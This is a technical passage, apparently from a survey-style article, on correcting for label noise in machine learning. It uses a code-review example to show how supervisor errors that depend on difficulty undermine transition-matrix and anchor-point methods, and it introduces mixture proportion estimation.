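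The rates also depended on which model had written the solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted as correct 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that stronger models make fewer surface errors, and their mistakes occur within otherwise consistent arguments. So if a developer measures a supervisor's error rates on today's model, those rates may be badly wrong for its successor.

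### Correcting with the averages

In the four-cell example, the supervisor's error rate over all positives is

(0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70) / 0.5 = 18%,

and the same calculation gives 6% for negatives. Both averages are accurate, yet neither is the error rate of any cell. Putting them into the correction formula gives:

| Cell | Share that passes | Corrected probability of "positive" | True probability |
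|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positives | 0.95 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Easy negatives | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Hard positives | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Hard negatives | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The impossible values are at least a warning. If the supervisor failed 18% of positives and passed 6% of negatives everywhere, no input could have a pass rate above 0.82 or below 0.06. Forward correction makes this warning easy to miss, since the model can only output probabilities between 0 and 1. The model would learn to output 1 for easy positives and 0 for easy negatives, but still 0.32 for hard positives. The developer would have to compare the predicted pass rates with the actual ones to notice the problem.

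The hard positives are also the only cell where the labels needed correcting. In the other three, most reviewers already give the right answer, so a majority vote would be enough. The averages come mostly from inputs whose labels needed no correction, and using them moves the hard positives from 0.30 to 0.32.

Wei and colleagues tested something close to this assumption by training networks on crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10 and on artificial labels with the same average error matrix, where errors depended only on the class. In the set with the most errors, which uses a wrong label whenever any of three workers gave one, forward correction with a single matrix reached 79.8% accuracy on the human labels and 86.9% on the artificial ones. The single matrix can't fully explain this gap, because networks trained without correction had a larger one, 77.7% against 86.7%. On the 100-class version,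 the gap for forward correction disappeared. Human errors on CIFAR-10 are therefore harder to learn from than artificial errors with the same average rates, but correction added only 0.2 points on the artificial labels, where the assumption was true.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a harsher test of this assumption. In this method, a model answers questions and a program rewards answers that match a recorded one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made half of the recorded answers to a set of mathematics problems wrong, using mistakes that the model itself had made. On a problem with a wrong recorded answer, the program rejects correct solutions and rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. On the other problems, the program is mostly right, so an average error rate doesn't describe either kind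 of problem.

They then ran forward correction with the true noise rates. This did not consistently improve on ordinary training, and every method they tried stayed 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below training on clean answers.

Human errors gave a similar result. Zhu and Kang checked 600 English questions from a dataset against the database queries people had written for them, and found that 372 of the queries were wrong. Models trained on the original queries with forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired ones. For one model, forward correction did clearly worse than no correction.

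### One matrix per difficulty level

If one matrix cannot serve both easy and hard inputs, the developer could use two. Among the hard inputs in the four-cell example, the pass rates are 0.30 and 0.10. If some of these inputs are certainly positive and some certainly negative, the higher rate is 1 − e₊ and the lower one is e₋ (the next section explains this reading). That gives error rates of 70% and 10%, which are correct, and the formula then returns

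(0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.70 − 0.10) = 1

for hard positives and 0 for hard negatives. The same procedure on the easy inputs gives 5% for both rates, and again the right labels. The supervisor was wrong about most hard positives, but the developer recovers them without a single true label.

This works only under four conditions. The first is that the developer can observe difficulty. If one easy positive with a pass rate of 0.95 is misfiled among the hard inputs, the error rate on positives looks like 5%, and every hard positive then comes out at 0.24. Some kinds of difficulty can be observed without true labels. Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with an estimate of difficulty that doesn't need them, and the trends held. But an estimate good enough to show a trend may still misfile individual inputs.

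The error rates must also be constant within each level. Suppose the supervisor errs on 60% of one half of the hard positives and on 80% of the other. The average is still 70%, but the pass rates are now 0.40 and 0.20. The developer uses the higher pass rate to estimate the error rate and gets 60%. With that estimate, the corrected probability of a positive label for the other half is only 0.33, so those inputs are labeled negative. Finer levels reduce this problem, but each new level has to meet all the conditions on its own, with fewer inputs.

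Each level must contain some inputs that are certainly positive and some that are certainly negative. If every input in a level has a pass rate of 0.30, we cannot tell from the marks whether they are all correct pieces that reviewers fail 70% of the time or all faulty pieces that reviewers pass 30% of the time.

Finally, the two error rates within the level must sum to less than 1. The rates of 70% and 10% sum to 0.80, so the repair works even though most examples of one class are mislabeled.

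If the error rate on hard positives rises from 70% to 95%, they pass 5% of the time and hard negatives pass 10% of the time, so faulty code passes more often than correct code. The developer sees only the two pass rates and assumes the higher one belongs to the positives. This gives estimated error rates of 90% on positives and 5% on negatives, which sum to 0.95 and so meet the condition. The formula then returns exactly 1 for the hard negatives and exactly 0 for the hard positives, reversing every hard label. The developer can't detect this from the data, because a supervisor who really had the estimated error rates would produce identical marks.

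Checking the supervisor's overall performance would not help much. Over all inputs, the error rates are now 23% and 6%, and the supervisor is right 85.5% of the time, down from 88%.

Such reversals may be uncommon, but they are plausible. The Python programmers' two error rates on the function about two lists, 8% and 90%, sum to 0.98, and with so few judgments the true sum could easily be above or below 1. Zhou and colleagues also found that their judges scored below chance on hard natural-language reasoning problems. Their score averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so it falls below one half exactly when the two error rates sum to more than 1.

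### Inferring the groups from the data

When nobody has recorded difficulty, a learner can try to infer it. *MIND* assumes that each input belongs to one of K hidden groups, each with its own error matrix. An input can also belong partly to several groups, in which case its matrix is a weighted average:

T(x) = Σₖ ωₖ(x) T⁽ᵏ⁾,

where ωₖ(x) is the probability that x belongs to group k. With K = 1 this is class-level transition, and with groups for "easy" and "hard" it is the repair above, except that the groups are now unknown.

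The method comes with an identifiability theorem, which assumes that each group has a region in the network's internal representation where inputs belong to that group alone. It also assumes that each group's matrix has full rank and is diagonally dominant, which for two labels means that both error rates are below 50%. Under these assumptions, the data determine the matrices and the group probabilities, apart from the numbering of the groups.

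The 50% limit already excludes the hard positives in the four-cell example, which the repair by difficulty level could handle. The argument also has gaps. The matrix is constant inside a region that belongs to one group, so the learner faces an ordinary class-level problem there, and several matrices can fit the same marks. In the earlier example of pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, error rates of 20%, 10% and zero all fitted, and all three matrices are diagonally dominant and have full rank. Like the repair by difficulty level, the theorem needs every region to contain inputs that certainly belong to each class.

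The other gap is in how the proof sketch handles inputs outside those regions. It recovers their group probabilities from "observed confusion patterns", but a confusion pattern pairs true labels with supervisor labels, and the learner has only the supervisor labels. Even someone who knew both matrices in the four-cell example could not classify an input from a pass rate of 0.30 alone. The input could be hard and certainly positive, or easy but ambiguous, with a 28% chance of being positive.

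In practice, the network computes the group probabilities from its own features. It estimates the matrices by comparing its current predictions with the supervisor's labels, as if the predictions were the truth. This is risky when the network has already learned the supervisor's mistakes. If it predicts "negative" for all hard inputs in the example, the estimated rate at which the supervisor wrongly passes hard negatives will be 20%, and there will be no hard positives on which to measure an error rate.

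Still, the method does well in experiments. On a 100-class picture set with 40% artificial errors, concentrated on pictures that resemble other classes, it reached 46.2% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for forward correction with one matrix and 31.6% without correction. Its estimated matrices also had less than half the error of the single-matrix estimate. On 3D room scans labelled by another model, using 16 groups instead of one raised the overlap score between predicted and true regions from 34.1% to 40.6%.

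Those scans suit the method because the labelling model's errors followed visible shapes. One group represented edges and another flat surfaces. When a reviewer consistently misses a certain kind of fault, the features may show no comparable pattern. According to the paper, its assumption may fail when error patterns look just like real features of the classes.

### When the matrix is known

Many researchers had blamed the poor results of correction on badly estimated matrices. Feng and colleagues tested this by supplying the true matrix. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under forward correction rose early in training and then collapsed. After long training, it was no better than with uncorrected labels.

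Their main explanation is that large networks memorise labels. They analyse a simplified case in which each input has one label and the network can fit every label separately. In this case, if the supervisor labels an input j, the corrected loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to produce j, which is the class with the largest entry in column j of the matrix.

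In the four-cell example, the memorising network repeats every mark, even with the right matrix for every cell. Hard positives are marked "negative" 70% of the time and hard negatives 90% of the time, so the network predicts "negative" for a hard input marked "negative". It predicts "positive" for a hard input marked "positive", because hard positives receive that mark 30% of the time and hard negatives 10%. The same happens with easy inputs. The network's accuracy is therefore 88%, the same as the supervisor's, whereas correction with the same matrices and unlimited marks would have given 100%.

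Feng and colleagues also offer an explanation for why accuracy rises before it falls. Early in training, the corrected loss pushes the network less strongly towards the observed label, so the network can still predict other classes. This slows memorisation but does not change its endpoint.

They also prove that a noisy label carries less information than a clean one. The difference is large for hard inputs. In the example, if positive and negative are equally likely beforehand, one mark on an easy input provides 0.71 bits of information about the true label, and one mark on a hard input provides 0.05. Knowing the matrix helps the developer interpret the marks, but it can't make up for how little information each mark on a hard input provides.

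More data or better training can help with the collapse, unlike with the reversed labels above. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per picture from one to ten, accuracy rose steadily. They also kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer on blended pairs of pictures. With 90% random errors on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 42.9% to 82.5%. On real errors in clothing pictures, however, the same method reached 61.9%, below the 69.0% from uncorrected training. A version that also trained the rest of the network reached 72.2%.

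### Why some researchers keep one matrix

The March 2026 paper on Neyman-Pearson classification by Zhang and colleagues openly assumes class-level transition. Neyman-Pearson methods are used when one kind of mistake is much worse than another, such as calling a malignant tumour benign. They cap the rate of the worse mistake and then minimise the rate of the others.

Zhang and colleagues assume one error rate per class because they expect errors in many real settings, such as crowdsourcing, to depend mainly on the class. The assumption also makes the problem tractable, since the inputs with each supervisor label are then a simple mixture of the true classes. They also assume that the logarithm of the ratio between two class densities is a linear function of chosen features. They prove that, under both assumptions, noisy labels alone determine the error rates, the class shares and the clean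 posteriors.

The argument from tractability is strong. If T(x) can vary freely, no such theorem exists, and a rough answer may be more useful than none. The appeal to crowdsourcing is weaker, because the crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10 failed a test of this assumption.

An imperfect correction can also improve training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies one to reinforcement learning. Its analysis allows error rates to differ between questions, but in practice it estimates a single pair of rates from a small calibration set and leaves difficulty-dependent rates to future work. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 points. They also cite a case where a checker's wrong rejections depended on the format of the answer, which violates the assumption of one error rate per class. Forward correction still raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

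The survey is less convincing on errors that cluster by question. A rule-based checker that wrongly rejects one answer to a question tends to reject other correct answers to it. Gupta and Joshi suggest that this may reflect the question's difficulty and need not refute the independence that the corrections assume. But if difficulty is the reason, the error rate varies from question to question, and a single pair of rates cannot describe this variation.

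Average error rates are enough for some purposes. In the four-cell example, 44% of all marks are positive, and the formula with average rates gives (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.76 = 50%, the true share of positives. A developer who only wants to know how much of the code is correct can therefore use one matrix, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. If the share of hard inputs doubled to 40%, the formula would give 42% even if the true share of positives were still 50%.

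Limits on a particular kind of error are much more fragile. Suppose the developer trains a model on the example's marks, and the model accepts all the easy positives but rejects all the hard ones, which are 20% of the correct code. To estimate that figure without true labels, the developer could use the average error rates to correct the probabilities of the rejected inputs, then add them up. The total is about 3% of all inputs, or 6% of the correct code. (This simple estimate assumes class-level transition and is not the procedure in the Neyman-Pearson paper.) A developer who had promised to reject no more than 10% of correct code would conclude that the model met the limit, when its true rate was twice the limit.

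## Anchor points: inputs whose true class is certain

A developer has to know the transition matrix to correct labels with a single one. Measuring the matrix directly requires true labels, which the developer lacks. With anchor points, the developer can estimate it from the supervisor's labels instead.

An anchor point for class i is an input that certainly belongs to that class, so that P(Y = i | X = x) = 1. (Some papers, including the one by Li and Cai, also use "anchor" for an example with a trusted label, which is a different idea and comes up in a later section.)

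The estimator follows from the identity η̃(x) = T(x)ᵀ η(x). At an anchor for class i, the clean posterior is 1 for class i and 0 for every other class, so the product picks out row i of the transition matrix:

P(Ỹ = j | X = x) = Tᵢⱼ(x).

If errors depend only on the true class, every input in a class shares the same row, so one anchor per class gives the whole matrix. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, prove this for any number of classes if the network has enough data and flexibility to learn the noisy posterior accurately. They were surprised that noisy probabilities alone could reveal the error rates.

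With two labels, the anchors are also easy to locate. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) shows that if the two error rates sum to less than 1, the pass rate is lowest for certainly faulty code, where it equals e₋, and highest for certainly correct code, where it equals 1 − e₊. If the pass rates in a dataset run from 15% to 90%, for example, reviewers pass 15% of faulty code and fail 10% of correct code.

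*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for estimating the transition matrix. The developer trains a model to predict the supervisor's labels, finds the input with the highest predicted probability of label i, and uses the predicted probabilities at that input as row i of the matrix.

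The procedure works only if anchors exist, if extreme labels reveal them, and if supervisors err on them at the same rate as on other inputs. Papers often treat these three conditions as one "anchor-point assumption", but errors on hard inputs affect each condition differently.

### Whether anchors exist

The claim that difficulty removes anchors is false as stated, because whether an input is an anchor depends on its true answer, not on anyone's confidence in that answer. A mathematical statement can be an anchor for "true" before anyone has proved it. If every input in a dataset determines its answer, every input is an anchor. In the four-cell example, the supervisor rejects the hard positives 70% of the time, but they are anchors just as the easy positives are.

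The definition of an anchor point doesn't require the input to be easy to judge. Liu and Tao expected their condition to hold in most classification problems, because an input far from the boundary between two classes probably belongs to one of them with near certainty. Such inputs are usually easy to judge, so the confusion between anchor points and easy inputs is understandable.

A class has no anchors when the recorded input never contains enough information to make that class certain. This can happen to one class but not the other. Suppose the learner is given code without its specification. A program that crashes as soon as it starts is faulty under almost any specification, so "faulty" still has anchors. "Correct" has none, because even well-written code may do something other than what the customer asked for.

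If the probability of being correct runs from 0 to 0.8 and reviewers, who do see the specification, err 10% of the time on both classes, the pass rates run from 10% to 74%. The estimator gets the error rate on faulty code right, at 10%, but overestimates the error rate on correct code, at 26%. Every corrected probability is then the true one divided by 0.8. Code with a 45% chance of being correct gets a corrected probability of 56%, so the model learns to pass it.

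Contested value judgments can also lack anchors. If reviewers rate advice as good or bad, the developer has to define "good" before the clean posterior has a value. If the true label is the considered opinion of a person drawn at random from some population, the clean posterior is the share of people who hold each opinion, and only advice that everyone agrees on is an anchor. If the true label is the verdict of a particular panel that always judges the same text the same way, every piece of advice is an anchor, even though the reviewers' accuracy is unchanged.

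A shortage of exact anchors need not be a disaster. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* widens the term to inputs that are almost certain to belong to a class. At such an input, the estimated row is an average of the true rows, weighted by the clean posterior. De Juan and colleagues bound the resulting error. With two labels and unlimited data, it is at most

2r / (1 − e₊ − e₋),

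where r is the chance that the purest inputs for a class do not belong to it. With error rates of 5% and r = 3%, the bound is 6.7 percentage points. In this case the exact error is smaller, 2.7 points.

Small errors in the matrix can still change which class is most likely when several classes have similar probabilities. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* gives an example with five classes in which the correct matrix makes the fourth class the most likely, at 30%, with the third at 25%. Altering two entries, which changes the matrix as a whole by 2%, puts the third class ahead, at 28% to the fourth's 26%.

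### Whether the supervisor's labels reveal them

The search for anchor points depends on a model's most extreme predictions, which are often its least reliable. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* shows that training on noisy labels makes this much worse. One of its experiments uses a version of CIFAR-10 in which 40% of the labels in each class are switched to a single other class. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true rows of the transition matrix, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the final model's accuracy.

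| Method | Error in the matrix | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors with the most extreme predictions | 39.1 | 65.4% |
| The same, with a learned revision of the matrix | 39.1 | 65.5% |
| Two-step estimate (Dual T) | 19.4 | 80.9% |
| Total variation regularization | 1.6 | 89.8% |

A matrix with no label errors would have scored 40. The anchor method therefore found almost none of the errors, presumably because the network predicted a single label with near certainty at the inputs selected as anchors. Every picture in CIFAR-10 is supposed to have a definite class, so a lack of anchors can't explain this result.

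*Dual T* (2020) reduces the problem by relying less on exact probabilities. It uses the network's predicted label as an intermediate label, counts how often each predicted label occurs with each supervisor label, and combines these counts with the network's predictions at the anchors. Counting labels is easier than estimating probabilities, but the method still has to find anchors.

De Juan and colleagues go further and avoid relying on single inputs. In the worst case, the error in an estimated probability at one input shrinks at the rate n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probability varies. With α = 2 and d = 100, halving the error takes 2⁵² times as many examples. Their method selects a group of inputs on which the supervisor most consistently gives label i, then counts all the labels in that group. Four times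 as many examples halve the sampling error, but any inputs in the group that belong to another class add a bias. On images of handwritten digits and a dataset of letters, this method's errors kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor method's errors levelled off.

With three or more classes, the search can pick an input from the wrong class even when the noisy posterior is known exactly. *Dual T* notes that the proof justifying the search covers only two classes. Suppose labellers call huskies "husky" 40% of the time and split the rest evenly between "wolf" and "coyote". They call wolves "wolf" 50% of the time, "husky" 45% and "coyote" 5%. The correct label is the most common one for both animals, but wolves are labelled "husky" more often than huskies are, so a search for husky anchor points would return wolves. De Juan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each label is more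 common in its own class than in any other.

All of these problems arise even if the supervisor has one error rate per class. When the error rate depends on difficulty, the search also returns only the easiest anchors. Among correct programs with definite answers, the pass rate is 1 − e₊(x), so the program with the highest pass rate is the one on which reviewers make the fewest errors.

It can also return inputs on which reviewers are confidently wrong. Suppose the four-cell example also contains a small group of faulty programs that 99% of reviewers pass. These now have the highest pass rate, so the estimator takes them as anchors for "correct" and puts the error rate on correct code at 1%. The corrected probability that these programs are correct is then exactly 1. Selecting a larger group, as de Juan and colleagues do, would protect the estimate when such programs are rare, because easy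 positives would outnumber them, but it would not make the selected inputs harder.

How often this happens depends on the task. When all three workers agreed on a picture in CIFAR-10N, only 0.8% of their labels were wrong, so unanimity is good evidence there. The Python programmers accepted the correct and incorrect assertions about the two lists almost equally often, so a search by pass rate could easily have ranked them in the opposite order.

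The supervisor's labels can't show whether the search has succeeded, because different error rates can fit the same marks. The choice between them matters for evaluating a model, too. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), two explanations of identical labels imply different calibration errors, 1/8 and 5/32. (Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the true frequencies.)

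Without confirmed anchors, the developer can still put an upper limit on the error rates. If the rates are the same for every input in a class, the rate at which reviewers pass faulty code can't exceed the lowest pass rate in the dataset. The two rates are equal only if the input with the lowest pass rate is certainly faulty, and the developer can't establish that from the marks alone.

### Whether anchors represent the other inputs

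Suppose that anchors exist and that the search finds real ones. In the four-cell example, the highest pass rate is 0.95, on easy positives, and the lowest is 0.05, on easy negatives. Both groups consist of true anchors. The estimator reports an error rate of 5% for each class, which is exactly right for the inputs it selected. With those rates, the correction formula gives:

| Cell | Share that passes | Corrected probability of "positive" | True probability |
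|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positives | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Easy negatives | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Hard positives | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Hard negatives | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |

The correction lowers the probability for hard positives from 0.30 to (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.28. The labels on these inputs most needed correcting, but the correction moves the probability in the wrong direction.

Using the supervisor's average error rates gave a similar answer, 0.32, but it also produced impossible values such as 1.17, which could alert the developer to a problem. The anchor method gives the developer no such warning, because it takes its error rates from the highest and lowest pass rates, which keeps every corrected probability between 0 and 1. It also gets the share of positive inputs wrong, which was the only thing the average rates got right. From the 44% of marks that are positive, it estimates that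 (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 43% of the inputs are positive, when the true share is 50%.

The developer would also think the supervisor is right 95% of the time instead of 88%, and would mistake the hard positives for ambiguous code with a 28% chance of being correct. The developer would then see no reason to hire a better reviewer for the hard positives, although a better reviewer could settle every one.

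More data does not help, because the estimate is already exact for the easy inputs. Nor does adding a hard anchor to the same matrix. A hard positive correctly shows an error rate of 70%, but combining that with the 5% rate for easy negatives gives the easy positives a corrected probability of (0.95 − 0.05) / 0.25 = 3.6. Each anchor gives the right row for inputs that are as difficult as it is. (Correction by difficulty level, described in the previous section, uses hard anchors for hard inputs.)

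If the developer knows that every question has a definite answer, they can detect this problem from the marks. Every input is then an anchor, so with two labels its pass rate must be either 1 − e₊(x) or e₋(x). Under a single matrix, only two pass rates could occur in the dataset. The four-cell example has four: 0.95, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Since the developer has already ruled out ambiguous code, the error rates must vary. The check needs enough marks per input to tell real differences in pass rates from chance, and it can show only that a single matrix is wrong, not which inputs the reviewers misjudged.

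Some tasks may come close to having one error rate per class. Patrini and colleagues call the class-level assumption an approximation and suggest that it suits dog breeds, bird species and narrow clothing categories, because non-experts may be unable to tell two such classes apart whichever example they see. If that is right, an anchor in such a class is as confusing as the other examples. The argument is harder to apply to code review, where "faulty" covers everything from a missing bracket to an error that appears only under rare conditions.

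De Juan and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that it works well in practice, even where errors may vary between inputs. This is compatible with the four-cell example, in which the anchor method gets the most likely label right on 90% of inputs, compared with 88% for the supervisor. All of its mistakes are on hard positives.

### Finding the matrix without finding anchors

Several methods weaken the anchor condition. The simplest, from *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, starts with a matrix estimated from the most extreme inputs. It then learns a correction to every entry together with the classifier, using held-out supervisor labels to decide when to stop. In the experiment on switched labels above, this left the matrix's error unchanged. Held-out labels can test whether a matrix and classifier together predict the supervisor well, but they can't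 distinguish between the many pairs that do so equally well.

*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces VolMinNet, which uses geometry instead. Each noisy posterior is a weighted average of the rows of the matrix. With three classes, the rows are the corners of a triangle that contains every noisy posterior, and the posteriors of anchors are at the corners. Without anchors, many triangles can enclose the same posteriors, and VolMinNet chooses the smallest.

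The smallest triangle is the right one if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". To see what this requires, draw all possible clean posteriors for three classes as an equilateral triangle, with certainty about a class at each corner, and draw the largest circle that fits inside. The area spanned by the actual clean posteriors must contain this circle, and no rotated copy of the triangle around the same circle may enclose them as well. For C classes, the circle becomes the set of vectors v with

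v₁ + … + v_C ≥ √(C − 1) · ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, and the clean posteriors must span a cone that contains this set.

This condition is weaker than requiring anchor points. Suppose the clean posteriors in a three-class dataset include 70%, 30% and 0% in all six orders, and no input is more than 70% certain to belong to any class. The dataset has no anchor points, but the condition holds and the matrix is identifiable. For each class, the condition still requires some inputs that have zero probability of belonging to that class.

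But the relaxation helps only with three or more classes, as Li and colleagues state. With two labels, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the condition requires inputs with clean posteriors at both ends. Those inputs are anchor points, so the relaxation does not help a developer who trains on "correct" and "faulty" labels. In the four-cell example, the smallest segment that contains all the pass rates runs from 0.05 to 0.95, which gives error rates of 5% and a corrected probability of 0.28 for hard positives, as before.

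Total variation regularization still needs anchors for every class in the sample, but nobody has to locate them. Label errors make inputs look more alike. If one program is certainly correct and another certainly faulty, their clean probabilities differ by 1, but their pass rates under a supervisor with 5% error rates differ by only 0.9. Any label noise left in the model's estimate of the clean posterior would shrink the differences in the same way. The method therefore considers all classifiers that fit the supervisor's labels when combined with some matrix, and looks for the one whose predictions differ most between inputs.

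This avoids relying on a network's most extreme predictions, which explains the large improvement on CIFAR-10 in the table above. On similar data, VolMinNet reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary anchor method, when Li and colleagues switched 45% of the labels in each class of CIFAR-10 to another class.

In these experiments, however, the artificial errors followed a single matrix, which both theorems also assume. In the four-cell example, making the predictions as different as possible stretches the pass rates from 0.95 to 1 and from 0.05 to 0. Total variation regularization therefore also gives hard positives a probability of 0.28. These methods deal with anchors that are missing or difficult to find, whereas the example has plenty that are easy to find but are easy inputs that don't represent the hard ones.

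### Building each input's matrix from parts

Part-dependent noise drops the single matrix. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, start from psychological evidence that people recognise objects by their parts, and propose that labelling errors come from parts too. The method first represents each input as a weighted combination of r parts, learned from a network's internal features, with weights h₁(x), …, hᵣ(x) that are never negative and sum to 1. It then gives each part j its own matrix P⁽ʲ⁾ and combines the matrices with the same weights:

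T(x) = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) P⁽ʲ⁾.

Here, an anchor for class i reveals only row i of T(x), and only at that input. This gives one equation for row i of the part matrices. At least r suitably different anchors for each class provide enough equations to solve for all the part matrices, and the formula then determines T(x) at every other input.

The method could solve the four-cell example if "easy" and "hard" were parts and the developer had a list of anchors from all four cells. The hard positives would show an error rate of 70% and the hard negatives 10%, both correct for their cells. Without such a list, Xia and colleagues find anchors by looking for extreme noisy posteriors, as earlier methods do. Those anchors would all come from the easy cells and have no weight on the hard part, so no equation would constrain that part's matrix.

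The formula has a further limit. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest term, so combining parts never makes an input harder than its hardest part. Consider Python functions that loop over a list and functions that delete items from a list. Suppose reviewers miss 5% of the faults in each kind. A function that deletes items from a list while looping over it can skip elements without any warning, and reviewers might miss 70% of such faults. If half of the function's weight falls on each part, the formula gives an error rate of

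½ × 5% + ½ × 5% = 5%.

The incorrect assertion about the two lists may have been hard in this way, since it fails only when an element is repeated in the first list and also appears in the second. A network could in principle learn this combination as a separate part, which would remove the limit. The developer would then need anchors that contain the new part, and a search for extreme labels would tend to miss them because the part is hard.

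The weights are another weakness. They measure how much each part helps to reconstruct the input. Xia and colleagues assume that the same weights describe how much each part contributes to labelling errors, and admit that this assumption might be strong. Two faulty functions that differ by a single character would have almost the same weights and therefore almost the same estimated error rate, even if reviewers caught one fault at once and overlooked the other.

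The method did well in tests with artificial errors. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, its best version reached 54.0% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for a revised single matrix and 38.9% without correction. But the tests drew each picture's error rate at random, and the picture's content affected only which wrong label it received. Hard pictures were no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones, so the tests don't show how well the method works when hard pictures are mislabelled more often.

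*MIND*, the method with hidden groups, needs regions of the network's feature space that each belong to one group alone. *MIND* argues that training will create these regions, because deep networks tend to squeeze each class's features into a small subspace. But the network is trained on the supervisor's labels, so if the supervisor rejects most hard positives, the network may place them among the negatives.

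The comparison is less favourable on real labels. On Clothing1M, the collection of a million clothing pictures, part-dependent correction reached 71.7%, against 71.0% for the revised single matrix and 68.9% without correction. Xia and colleagues took this as a sign that the errors depend on the individual picture. They are probably right, given how well a network could predict the wrong labels in the same collection. But VolMinNet, which uses the same matrix for every picture, later reached 72.4% in the same setting. Differences of about a point in overall accuracy are weak evidence of how well a method handles hard inputs, particularly if most test pictures are easy.

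## Irreducibility: classes that do not contain each other

The anchor estimator takes its error rates from a few extreme inputs. A related method compares all the code that reviewers passed with all the code that they failed, and estimates how much of each set belongs in the other. It doesn't need anchor points to exist. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) developed the underlying theory for data with no labelled examples of one class. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) applied it to labels that can be wrong in both directions.

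### The contamination model

Let P₁ be the distribution of truly correct code over inputs, and P₀ the distribution of truly faulty code. Let P̃₁ and P̃₀ be the distributions of the code that reviewers marked "correct" and "faulty". The contamination model links them:

P̃₀ = (1 − π₀)P₀ + π₀P₁

P̃₁ = (1 − π₁)P₁ + π₁P₀

π₀ is the share of failed code that is correct, and π₁ is the share of passed code that is faulty. They differ from the error rates e₊ and e₋, which give the chance of a wrong mark for code of a known class. In the four-cell example, the supervisor fails 18% of the correct code, and 16.1% of the failed code is correct. Bayes' rule converts between the two kinds of rate.

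The equations also require the correct code among the failures to have distribution P₁, the same as correct code in general, so these wrongly marked pieces must look like a random draw from all correct code. This is how class-level transition appears in the contamination model. Blanchard and colleagues say they study random label noise and leave aside errors that depend on the features of the input.

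The assumption suits the problem that prompted the work. Certain radiation detectors respond to both neutrons and gamma rays, and physicists want to tell the two apart by the shape of the electrical pulse. They can label pulses roughly by flight time, because gamma rays arrive sooner. Some neutrons still arrive in the gamma-ray window, because they came from the background or from a fission just before the one being measured. Whether a neutron arrives in that window has no obvious connection with how hard its pulse is to recognise.

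### The largest share of one distribution in another

Estimating the contamination is a case of mixture proportion estimation. A distribution F is a mixture of two others,

F = (1 − κ)G + κH,

and the learner has samples from F and H but none from G. The task is to estimate κ, the share of H in F.

Without further assumptions, the task has no unique answer. If H really makes up 30% of F, someone can claim that it makes up only 10% and count the other 20% as part of G. The data do set an upper limit, though. Write κ*(F|H) for the largest share of H that F could contain. If the distributions have densities f and h, this maximal proportion is the lowest density ratio:

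κ*(F|H) = min f(x)/h(x), over the inputs x that H can produce.

For continuous inputs, the minimum becomes an infimum that ignores sets of probability zero. The minimum ratio sets the limit because subtracting a growing multiple of H from F has to stop once some input has no probability left, and this happens first where f is smallest relative to h. Suppose F gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to two kinds of input, and H gives 0.5 to each. The ratios are 0.4 and 1.6, so F contains at most a 40% share of H. Subtracting that share leaves only the second kind of input.

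A distribution G is irreducible with respect to H if κ*(G|H) = 0, meaning that G contains no share of H. Two distributions are mutually irreducible if each is irreducible with respect to the other. When F is a mixture of G and H, and G is irreducible with respect to H, G adds nothing to the share of H in F, so the largest possible share of H is also the true one.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) turns the subtraction into an algorithm. For each candidate share, the algorithm removes that much of H from F and measures how far the remainder is from the nearest valid probability distribution. Under a condition related to the existence of anchors, this distance is zero up to the true share and rises beyond it.

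### Why the solution is unique

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the two observed distributions determine π₀, π₁, P₀ and P₁ uniquely if the total contamination π₀ + π₁ is below 1 and P₀ and P₁ are mutually irreducible.

The proof first removes an unknown from each equation. The equation for P̃₀ contains two distributions that nobody observes, P₀ and P₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

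P̃₀ = (1 − π̃₀)P₀ + π̃₀P̃₁, where π̃₀ = π₀/(1 − π₁).

Now P₀ is the only unobserved distribution, so this is a mixture proportion problem with F = P̃₀ and H = P̃₁. Irreducibility makes the answer the lowest density ratio, π̃₀ = κ*(P̃₀|P̃₁). The same argument with the classes exchanged gives π̃₁ = κ*(P̃₁|P̃₀). The contamination is then

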